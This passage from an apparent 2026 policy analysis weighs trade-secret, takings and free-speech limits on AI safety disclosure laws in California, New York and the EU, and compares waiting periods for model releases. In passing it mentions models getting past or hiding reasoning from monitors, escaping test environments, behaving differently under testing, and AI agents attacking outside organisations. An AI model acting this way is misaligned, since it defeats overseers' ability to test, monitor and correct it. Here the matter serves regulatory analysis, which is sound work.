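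The developer of Model X might claim protection for three facts before release.

A training compute figure of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP has a good chance of qualifying as a trade secret in all three places. A rival could combine it with what it knows about chips to estimate the model's cost and size, and later compare it with the model's test scores to judge how efficient the training was. The claim is much weaker for the fact that the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, since outsiders would assume that about any leading developer's next model. The claim for the exact figure also weakens after release, when researchers can make rough estimates, although an estimate that is off by a factor of two doesn't make the exact figure public.

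A developer has a weak claim to trade-secret protection for a score, such as 70% on a test of dangerous biology skills. A rival can't use the number to build a better model, and developers often publish such scores in system cards. Trade-secret law doesn't protect a result just because it might embarrass the company or worry its investors. The developer has a better claim to the test questions and the methods it used to draw out the model's abilities. It could still redact the score on public safety grounds if publishing it would show criminals which model was worth stealing.

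The 1939 *Restatement* lists the date fixed for "bringing out a new model" among its examples of business information that is not a trade secret. The example was meant for ordinary products, but the same reasoning applies to an AI model launch planned for 1 September, because the date concerns a single event rather than something the business uses continuously. California's definition doesn't require continuous use, so a developer would have a somewhat better claim there. In the EU, it could call the date confidential business information. Any protection ends when the company announces the launch.

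A developer that calls a whole filing a trade secret is therefore usually claiming too much. The first court to consider a trade secret claim against an AI disclosure law was not persuaded by general statements. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It said that revealing the sources and sizes of its datasets and how it cleaned them could let rivals copy its training strategy, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The judge found that xAI had not shown that the law required it to reveal protected trade secrets.

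### Whether forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property protected by this clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. It objected when the law let the agency publish some of that data and use it to assess competitors' products.

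The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so publishing data from that period could be a taking. After September 1978, companies had notice under the law that the agency could disclose their data, so a company that still chose to register a pesticide had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

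On this reasoning, a developer would have a weak case against the current rule on internal-use summaries, because OES keeps them confidential and the trade secrets in them remain protected. If California changed the law in 2028 and published the summaries from 2026 and 2027, the developer would be in the same position as Monsanto with its data from the 1970s. If the state published only summaries filed after the change, the developer's claim would be harder to win.

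A developer's takings claim might still succeed, because later courts have read *Monsanto* more narrowly. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish, even though the companies knew the terms when they sold cigarettes there. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit that people must give up property to obtain. A developer could argue that the same is true of selling access to a chatbot. The state could respond that models that might contribute to mass deaths are more like the pesticides at issue in *Monsanto*.

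LawAI, a research institute, describes trade secret protections, such as the right to redact, as a "safety valve" that may reduce transparency but also makes a state less exposed to takings claims. A developer that is allowed to redact its secrets would struggle to argue that the state forced it to publish them. It would have to show that the state wrongly rejected a particular redaction.

### Whether forced disclosure violates free speech

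The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), as LawAI explains, the government may generally require commercial disclosures of "purely factual and non-controversial information" if the rule passes an easy test of reasonableness. Laws that compel other speech can face strict scrutiny, a test that laws often fail.

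xAI raised this objection as well as the takings claim when it sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. It asked for a preliminary injunction in January, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, and the judge refused in early March. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

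This was a victory for California but a limited one, since the judge left open the possibility that xAI would win with better evidence. On appeal the state argued that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

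AB 2013 differs from the laws on frontier models in two ways. First, it doesn't apply to a model before release, because it covers systems that are "publicly available to Californians" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Second, it mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as where data came from and when they collected it, whereas a summary of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction.

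The Ninth Circuit has been stricter about laws that make companies predict harms. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to give these reports to the state on request, and the state had to keep them confidential. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential, and that the requirement probably violated it. So keeping internal-use summaries secret would not fully protect SB 53 from a First Amendment challenge.

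A climate case from November 2026 suggests a similar distinction. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The US District Court for the Central District of California had earlier refused to block either law, in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. By analogy, a state could probably require developers to report a compute figure, which resembles a company's measurement of its own emissions, but a duty to describe the chance of a catastrophe looks more like the reporting requirements the Ninth Circuit blocked.

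California could reasonably reply that the children's law made businesses judge whether lawful content was harmful, which is controversial in a way that a model's success rate at hacking is not. It could add that SB 53 lets a developer use its own methods and words. But a developer could answer that when a model gives advice on weapons, the danger also lies in the content. The public risk summaries in transparency reports seem more open to challenge than the confidential ones, because they make a company tell its customers that its product might be dangerous.

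No court appears to have ruled on either constitutional objection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, the requirement to file confidentially could survive because both laws are severable, meaning a court can remove one provision and leave the rest in force. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

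One reason to keep filings confidential is to encourage candour. A developer that expected its summary to appear in the newspapers might have its lawyers cut it to half a page, which might well be lawful. But even with confidentiality, developers have an incentive to be brief, because the summary goes to a state whose Attorney General can sue them, and New York's office has to consider handing it over.

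Aviation shows how protecting people who report their own mistakes can help make them candid. Pilots send such reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. The two state laws do roughly the opposite, hiding the content from the public while leaving the developer exposed to penalties.

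Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality, though only for the details. An exact account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone steal or misuse the model. But developers already publish general findings about such problems in system cards and leave out the sensitive details.

The argument from competition is harder to judge. If rivals learned in March that Model X was in training, they might rush their own models and test them less. But they may rush anyway because they suspect a similar model is coming. Nobody seems to have good evidence on which effect is larger. In either case, the disclosure hurts the developer commercially, at least until the launch.

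The main complaint against secrecy is that outsiders can't check the developer. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework because both the framework and the system card were public. An outside group couldn't make the same comparison with an internal-use summary because it is confidential. If a model never leaves the company, there may be no public document to compare.

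Defenders of confidential filing can reply that an expert regulator with the full document can scrutinize it better than the public can with a redacted one. This is a good argument in the case of the AI Office, which gets a long report with sample transcripts and can ask for more, but a poor one in the case of OES, which may get a few paragraphs and has no express duty to review them.

Secrecy also protects the regulator from scrutiny. Outsiders would have no ordinary way of finding out if OES left an alarming summary unread or repeatedly asked developers pointless questions. Legislators would normally check for such failures, but SB 53 doesn't clearly let OES show them a summary. New York's office probably can show one to a legislative committee, if the committee counts as a governmental entity.

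### Aggregated or delayed publication

An office could publish yearly totals without publishing any filing. It could report how many developers had sent summaries, how many were late, and how many summaries described a model that had reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds. The first two numbers would show whether companies are complying without revealing any trade secret. OES could probably publish them now, since counting filings doesn't reveal their contents.

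New York has a clearer basis for going further. From 2028, its office must include in its annual report any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That could include general findings from internal-use summaries, provided they don't compromise trade secrets or security.

Aggregation protects confidentiality poorly when few companies file, and perhaps half a dozen developers would file in a given state. If the office reported that one of them had a model able to hide its reasoning from monitors, journalists would soon try to guess which one, and the others would have a strong incentive to deny it was theirs. The office could combine several years or use broad categories, but either step would make the report less informative.

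Delaying publication avoids that problem because most of these secrets lose their value over time. A launch date is worthless to rivals after the launch, and a compute figure matters less once the next generation of models is out. A law could require a summary to become public a year after the developer files it, with redactions for details that are still dangerous. If a developer began using a model internally in January and selling it in September, the public would see the January assessment the following January, while people were still using the model. If the developer never released the model, the public would learn of its existence when the summary was published.

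There are precedents for putting a time limit on secrecy. The Court of Justice held in *Baumeister* (2018) that business information at least five years old is normally no longer secret, unless the company shows otherwise. Five years is a long time for an AI model. In March 2026 the New York Assembly passed a bill that would limit public-records exemptions for material submitted to state agencies to renewable three-year periods, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly limits FOIL exemptions to three‑year periods in bid to increase transparency* (2026). Even if the bill became law, it might not affect an exemption written into the RAISE Act itself.

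Delayed publication would not help people who want to object before a launch, and developers might write blander summaries if they knew the public would eventually read them. Legislators would also have to apply the rule only to future filings, because summaries that developers have already sent to OES under a promise of confidentiality are the kind of material *Monsanto* protects.

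## Waiting periods and powers to delay a release

An authority can be sure of having time to act on a filing, secret or public, before a release only if the developer has to wait after sending it. A waiting period is the time after a notice when the notifier may not proceed. Once it ends, the notifier can go ahead unless the authority has intervened.

Suppose a developer files with an authority on 1 June and is ready to launch that day:

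- If the law requires only notice, it can launch on 1 June.
- With a 30-day waiting period, it can launch on 1 July, provided the authority does nothing.
- If the law requires approval, it can launch when the authority agrees, which might be in July or in December.
- If the authority has only a power of recall, the developer can launch on 1 June but may later have to take the model back.

A waiting period and an approval rule differ most when the responsible office is too busy to review the notices it receives. Developers can still release their models once a waiting period ends, but an approval rule blocks every release until the office acts.

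### Filing and releasing on the same day

The EU, California and New York have no waiting period for AI models. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to send the threshold notice, but a developer that sent its notice on 15 March could sell the model on 16 March without breaching that article.

The closest thing to a waiting period is the Code of Practice's two-week gap between confirming a safety framework and placing a model on the market. But the gap starts when the company itself approves the framework, and a company that already has a confirmed framework doesn't have to wait.

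In the two states, internal-use summaries are due on a regular schedule and transparency reports are due at launch, so neither requirement delays a release. New York's registration rule imposes no waiting period either, since a developer can file its disclosure statement, pay its share of the office's costs and start work the same day.

The attorneys general of both states can seek penalties, but neither state's frontier AI law lets them delay or block a model's release. New York's legislators removed a direct ban on dangerous releases before the current version of the law took effect. The Act's remedy against an unregistered developer is financial, with a penalty of $1,000 a day from the office and probably a civil penalty as well.

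General law gives states more power to delay a release. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, which could include operating a model without registration. The developer could end such a case by submitting the registration form, so the delay would be short and unrelated to the model's safety. In California, Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Such an injunction could restrict a model, but the state would first have to persuade the court that the company had probably broken those laws.

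### What the European Commission can do instead

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to question developers, test their models, demand changes and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence, although the Commission doesn't always have to follow that order.

The AI Office can first request information. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* lets it ask for the documents that developers must keep under the Act and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It could therefore ask for Model X's scores on hacking tests months before the Model Report is due. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline for the answer.

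The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it may do this to check compliance when a developer's answers are insufficient. It may also do it to investigate systemic risk, without having to request documents first.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets officials ask for the source code, the weights, the servers and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they do with the model, because the developer could otherwise see the test questions and train the model to handle them.

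The power closest to a veto is in the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with its obligations under Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern
- restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it

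The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If a developer's risk assessment is poor, the Commission probably can't simply order a better one under Article 93. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or threaten a fine for breaching Article 55. Oddly, the power to restrict or recall a model is the most drastic of the three but doesn't require such a finding.

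A developer can avoid a measure by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. For example, the developer of Model X might promise to give only vetted security firms access to its hacking abilities.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring a measure, breaking the Act's other rules, and refusing to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for such refusals.

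Fines are also the only penalty the Act sets out for defying a request under Article 93. If a developer launched Model X after the Commission had asked it not to, the Commission could fine the company, but the model would be on sale in the meantime. Few large companies would openly defy such a request, because they have many other dealings with the Commission.

### How long the steps take

The Act sets no deadline by which the Commission must finish any of this.

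| Step | Developer's deadline | Commission's deadline | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Set in each request | None | Yes |
| Evaluation of a model | Set in the decision requesting access | None | None |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Set by the Commission | None | None |
| Fine | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | Five years after the conduct ends, or longer if the Commission takes investigative steps | None |

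Consulting the AI Board could be slow, because the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. But Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so the AI Office could presumably consult the members in writing.

Take Model X, which finishes pre-training on 27 May and launches on 1 September. A fairly brisk procedure might go like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | AI Office asks for test results, with three weeks to reply |
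| 29 June | Developer replies, and the AI Office starts a two-week consultation of the Board |
| 13 July | Commission requests access within ten days |
| 23 July | Three weeks of testing begin |
| 13 August | Testing ends |
| 20 August | Commission requests mitigation |

The procedure takes 73 days. If officials start in early June, the developer has 12 days left to fix the problem before launch. But at that point officials have only a compute estimate and a general safety framework, and they would need a reason to pick out Model X. If they start only after reading the Model Report on launch day, the procedure ends on 13 November. None of the steps suspends the launch by itself.

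Fines take much longer. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent, and notes that the Commission's early cases under it produced no fines in their first year. The Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model in that time.

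### Stopping a model that is not yet on the market

The wording of Article 93 mostly suits models that people can already use, since a developer can only recall a model it has supplied. But "restrict the making available on the market" can reasonably include a model's first supply, because a complete ban on supply is the strongest restriction.

A developer could object that the Act doesn't apply to its model before launch, and that Article 93 is in a chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance. The Commission could point to the threshold notice, which can be due before training. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, also thinks the Act applies this early to models a developer plans to sell in the EU. The Commission seems to have the better argument on this point, but its case is much weaker for a model the developer never plans to supply there.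 Even so, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

The Commission has also given itself a more explicit power in Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, which allows interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

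The Commission therefore cannot stop a launch on evidence of danger alone. Suppose the developer of Model X reports that the model could disable a power grid but considers its safeguards adequate. The Commission would have to find that the developer had apparently failed in its duty to mitigate the risk, which is a matter of judgement. A missed threshold notice would be easier to prove, so even this seemingly minor omission could become the legal ground for stopping a launch if officials also had evidence of urgent danger.

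The interim power may not survive a court challenge. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act has no express provision for interim measures on general-purpose models. The Commission adopted its implementing regulation mainly under two articles of the AI Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. Under EU law, an implementing regulation can't add to the act it implements, and a power to block a product looks like an addition.

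The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only describes an urgent way of doing so. That is a decent argument, but Article 101 provides for fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", and a developer could argue that an interim order isn't one. A careful Commission would probably make an Article 93 request alongside the order.

### What the Commission has done so far

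The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent out requests for information, as tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. Some requests were about safety and security, others about copyright and transparency. The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' hacking also concerned past events, so they were not a review of an upcoming release.

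On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. It is not publicly known to have done so, or to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, apparently with access the companies had granted voluntarily. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and this doubt is one obstacle to going further.

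The Commission's caution is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are regular talks with a developer's staff, its "first tool of choice", and says it would use formal powers where the talks are not sufficient. Talks can also delay a release if a developer postpones a launch to avoid a dispute, but outsiders would rarely find out. They also depend on goodwill, as the Commission's months of asking for access to Mythos showed.

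The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

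### Mergers, chemicals and Chinese chatbots

Other authorities have made companies wait for decades, and their records give some idea of what a waiting period for AI models might do.

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. The wait is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. If the agencies need to know more, they send a "second request" for documents, and the companies must wait another 30 days after answering it. Since the answer can be millions of pages long, the process often takes most of a year. If the agencies still object, they have to persuade a court to stop the deal.

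In the fiscal year that ended in September 2022, companies reported 3,152 transactions, and the agencies sent second requests for 47 of them, or about 1.5%. The agencies took enforcement action against 50 mergers that year, including some that companies had reported earlier or had not needed to report. Companies that close a deal too soon can face penalties of more than $50,000 a day, about fifty times what New York's office can charge an unregistered AI developer.

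The US rule for new chemicals also sets a waiting period, but since 2016 it has worked much more like an approval requirement. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts production, and the agency can extend its review to 180 days. Until 2016, the manufacturer could start production when the review period ended. Congress then changed the law so that production can't start until the EPA has decided whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk.

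In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had typically finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews by the 90-day deadline since the rule changed. Under the old rule, a chemical could go on the market if its review was late, but now both harmless and dangerous chemicals are kept off the market until the review is finished.

The older record is more useful for AI because it shows how a regulator acted with little safety information. The same auditors reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data, so EPA scientists usually had to predict a chemical's effects from its resemblance to known ones. The agency had still acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals it had reviewed, or roughly 11%. An AI regulator with only a compute estimate would find prediction harder,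 because two models with the same compute can differ far more in what they can do than two molecules with nearly the same structure.

Of these three systems, only China's deals with AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and companies must finish the process before launch. The process has no reliable time limit and often takes months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, although the rules were unfinished for much of that time.

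The tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. A 2024 technical standard called for testers to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and find at least 90% of its answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it was not supposed to answer. Many of the listed risks are political, such as undermining the socialist system. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. They don't publish how many they turned down or delayed.

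| System | Usual wait | If the authority does nothing | Known rate of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | 30 days | The deal may close | Second requests for about 1.5% of deals in 2022 |
| US new chemicals | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Since 2016, the manufacturer must keep waiting | Action on about 11% of chemicals by 2005 |
| Chinese public AI services | No fixed period, often months | The company must keep waiting | Not published |

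China's experience shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping companies from releasing them. It is weak evidence that such a review would catch catastrophic risks, since a model can give acceptable answers to political questions and still be very good at hacking. The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, including those it uses internally.

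### Farrell's proposal

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain wants the EU to go beyond a waiting period and require authorisation before a systemic-risk model can go on the market. He proposed this for future revisions of the AI Act two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos publicly, but nothing obliged its competitors to be as careful. He notes that a week before his article, OpenAI had announced a similarly capable model with far fewer restrictions on access.

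Farrell points out that EU law doesn't usually leave such decisions to private companies when the product is a drug, an aircraft, a chemical or a medical device. The AI Act itself requires an assessment before some high-risk systems, such as software for employment or law enforcement, go on the market. He finds it anomalous that it doesn't require one for the most powerful models.

Drugs and aircraft are good comparisons because a public authority examines the evidence before anyone can use them. The other comparisons are looser. For most employment software, the developer carries out the AI Act's assessment itself, and those rules won't apply until December 2027. REACH imposes a short waiting period on chemicals. A manufacturer can usually start production three weeks after registering a substance if it hears nothing from the European Chemicals Agency, which checks only that the file is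 complete. Farrell's examples therefore support some kind of check before release more clearly than they support full authorisation.

### The argument for a waiting period

A waiting period is the more modest option, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. Some harms can't be undone after a release.
2. A regulator can learn enough about a model during the wait.
3. It would act on what it learned.
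4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

Congress introduced the merger rule in 1976 because completed mergers are hard to undo. The government had successfully challenged El Paso Natural Gas's 1957 purchase of a rival pipeline company, but it took until 1974 to separate the two businesses. An AI release can be even harder to reverse. If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's network and destroy patient records on the day of its release, withdrawing the model the next day won't restore them.

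A developer could object that most leading models run on their developers' own servers, where the developers can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards within hours and open access gradually. It could add that developers learn more from a month of cautious use by real customers than from another month of tests. This objection is strong for hosted models but fails for open weights, which suggests that open-weight releases should have a longer waiting period than others.

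Skilled public testers can examine a frontier model within weeks. Farrell notes that the UK AI Security Institute published results from extensive tests of Mythos's hacking abilities within six days of the model's announcement, though the institute may have had access for longer. Such testers are expensive, and Farrell reports that the UK offers technical experts double the regular civil service salary. The AI Office has since filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which was vacant when Farrell wrote.

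Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose controlling AI at the level of the model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that safety depends largely on how and where people use a model. A persuasive email could be sent by a salesperson or a fraudster, and neither the model that writes it nor a person testing the model before release has the information to tell which. On this view, a regulator could study a model for 30 days and still learn little about the harm it will do.

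Their point is right about persuasive emails and most other everyday misuse, but less convincing about the dangers a waiting period is meant to address. If a model can break into a well-defended network without help, testers can find that out before release, whatever its future users intend. If testers don't find an ability, the model may still have it, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test, and users may later find better ways to draw the ability out. A short review would therefore be better at catching obvious dangers than at certifying that a model is safe.

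The usefulness of a waiting period would also depend on when it started. A 30-day wait starting from a threshold notice would be nearly useless, because the model may not exist yet. Testers would have something to check if the wait started from a complete Model Report instead. Developers may still be adjusting safeguards at that point, so the rule could let them add safeguards during the wait without restarting it, but not increase the model's capabilities.

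Sceptics may doubt that the Commission would act on what it learns, since it has yet to use any power stronger than a request for information, even after AI agents attacked outside organisations. Stopping an American company's model would also risk a dispute with the US government. If a regulator never intervened, the waiting period would only delay releases.

Supporters can answer that a rule may change what companies do even if officials rarely intervene. Companies drop some mergers, and redesign others, because they expect the agencies to object. A developer that knew officials would spend a month with its model might test it more carefully beforehand. The number of blocked releases doesn't measure this effect, so supporters shouldn't claim too much for it. A waiting period also makes it easier for officials to act, because postponing a launch is far less disruptive than withdrawing a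 product from millions of customers.

**Costs and benefits.** The premises so far multiply rather than add up, which a simple formula makes clear. A wait is worthwhile if

q × d × a × H > t × c

Here q is the chance that the release as planned would cause an irreversible disaster, d is the chance that the regulator would detect the danger in time, and a is the chance that it would then act effectively. H is the cost of the disaster, t is the number of days of delay, and c is the cost of each day of delay to the developer and its customers.

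Suppose, for illustration, that q is 1%, d and a are each 50%, and H is $100 billion. The expected benefit of waiting is then $250 million. If each day costs $10 million, a 30-day wait costs $300 million, which is more than the benefit. A 14-day wait costs $140 million and is worthwhile if the regulator can learn as much in that time. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the damage threshold in the state laws, the benefit falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the cost of a one-day wait. On assumptions like these, a waiting period makes sense only for the few models that might cause enormous harm.

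Nobody knows the value of q, and people who disagree about waiting periods mostly disagree about that number. The real delay may be shorter than t, because a developer can prepare its launch during the regulator's review. Each day of delay may also do harm beyond the developer's lost sales. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws can help hospitals repair theirs, and delaying its release leaves those flaws open longer. Giving defenders early access during the wait would turn this harm into a benefit, but the developer would have to trust many more outsiders with the model.

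Narayanan and Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing, because these are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of control. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving defences against the attacks that AI makes easier. Their objection applies more to Farrell's authorisation than to a wait of a few weeks, which would not decide who may build a model. But even a short wait would favour large companies somewhat, because they can withstand a month's delay more easily than start-ups can.

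The hardest objection to an EU waiting period is that it would not apply elsewhere. If a developer launched Model X in the United States in August and in Europe in September, an attacker in Texas could use it against a hospital in Lyon before the hospital's security staff could get it. Supporters can reply that developers often prefer a single worldwide launch and might delay it everywhere, but American companies had Mythos months before ENISA did, which suggests otherwise. An EU waiting period would therefore work best for models that developers launch in Europe first, or if the United States adopted one too. So far the United States has only a voluntary arrangement for up to 30 days' early access and several bills in Congress.

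## Federal notice and review in the United States

Congress has never passed a statute requiring developers to tell the US government about a frontier model before releasing it, so presidents have relied on executive orders, statutes written for other purposes and promises from the companies. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't bind a private company unless Congress has already given the president that power.

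*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members of Congress were far from a consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

### The 2023 reporting duty

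The United States had a federal reporting duty for just over a year, and it covered more than the EU's threshold notice does. President Biden ordered it in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The reporting duty was one of the few parts aimed at companies.

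Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The reports had to cover:

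- the company's training plans, and how it would protect the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

The Commerce Department collected its first answers through a pilot survey in early 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

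Under that rule, the developer of Model X, which estimates its compute on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. The EU's deadline is a month earlier, but BIS would have learned more, because it could have asked for red-team results after the next quarterly notice, due on 15 July. If BIS had sent its questions by 20 July, the answers would have been due by 19 August, 13 days before the launch on 1 September. The developer would have owed the same reports if it had built Model X only for its own researchers, because the duty applied to training a model, whether or not it was put on the market.

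Neither the order nor the proposed rule let Commerce delay a release. Critics also said that Biden was stretching a law about defence production to regulate a commercial technology. BIS could answer that it already used the same power to survey other industries, and that asking questions isn't regulating. That answer would have been much harder to give for a rule that blocked a release.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*), and BIS never finalised its rule. Congress granted the power to collect information in the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use it again as long as the Act remains in force.

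Voluntary testing has continued. Anthropic and OpenAI have let a Commerce Department centre, now best known as CAISI, test their models before deployment since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same. The government can learn far more from these tests than from a compute figure, but developers can decline them.

### The June 2026 order

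Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed the administration's approach. In late May the White House seemed ready to sign an order on advanced AI but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The main difference was that the voluntary review fell from 90 days to 30, according to a commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

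Section 3 of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

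- ask whether a model it is developing qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order places the 30 days before partner access, although people often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose the developer of Model X plans to give the model to selected companies on 1 July and to the public on 1 September. Government testers could have it from 1 June, three months before the public launch, while the EU's AI Office might not get the Model Report until 1 September. The order doesn't make clear when the 30 days would start if the developer skipped partner access. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the model for two days would still comply with the text.

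The trigger is a measured ability rather than compute, so it can cover small but capable models, though only once there is a model to test. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not be a covered frontier model, though it might well present a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know whether its model qualifies unless it asks. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

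### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

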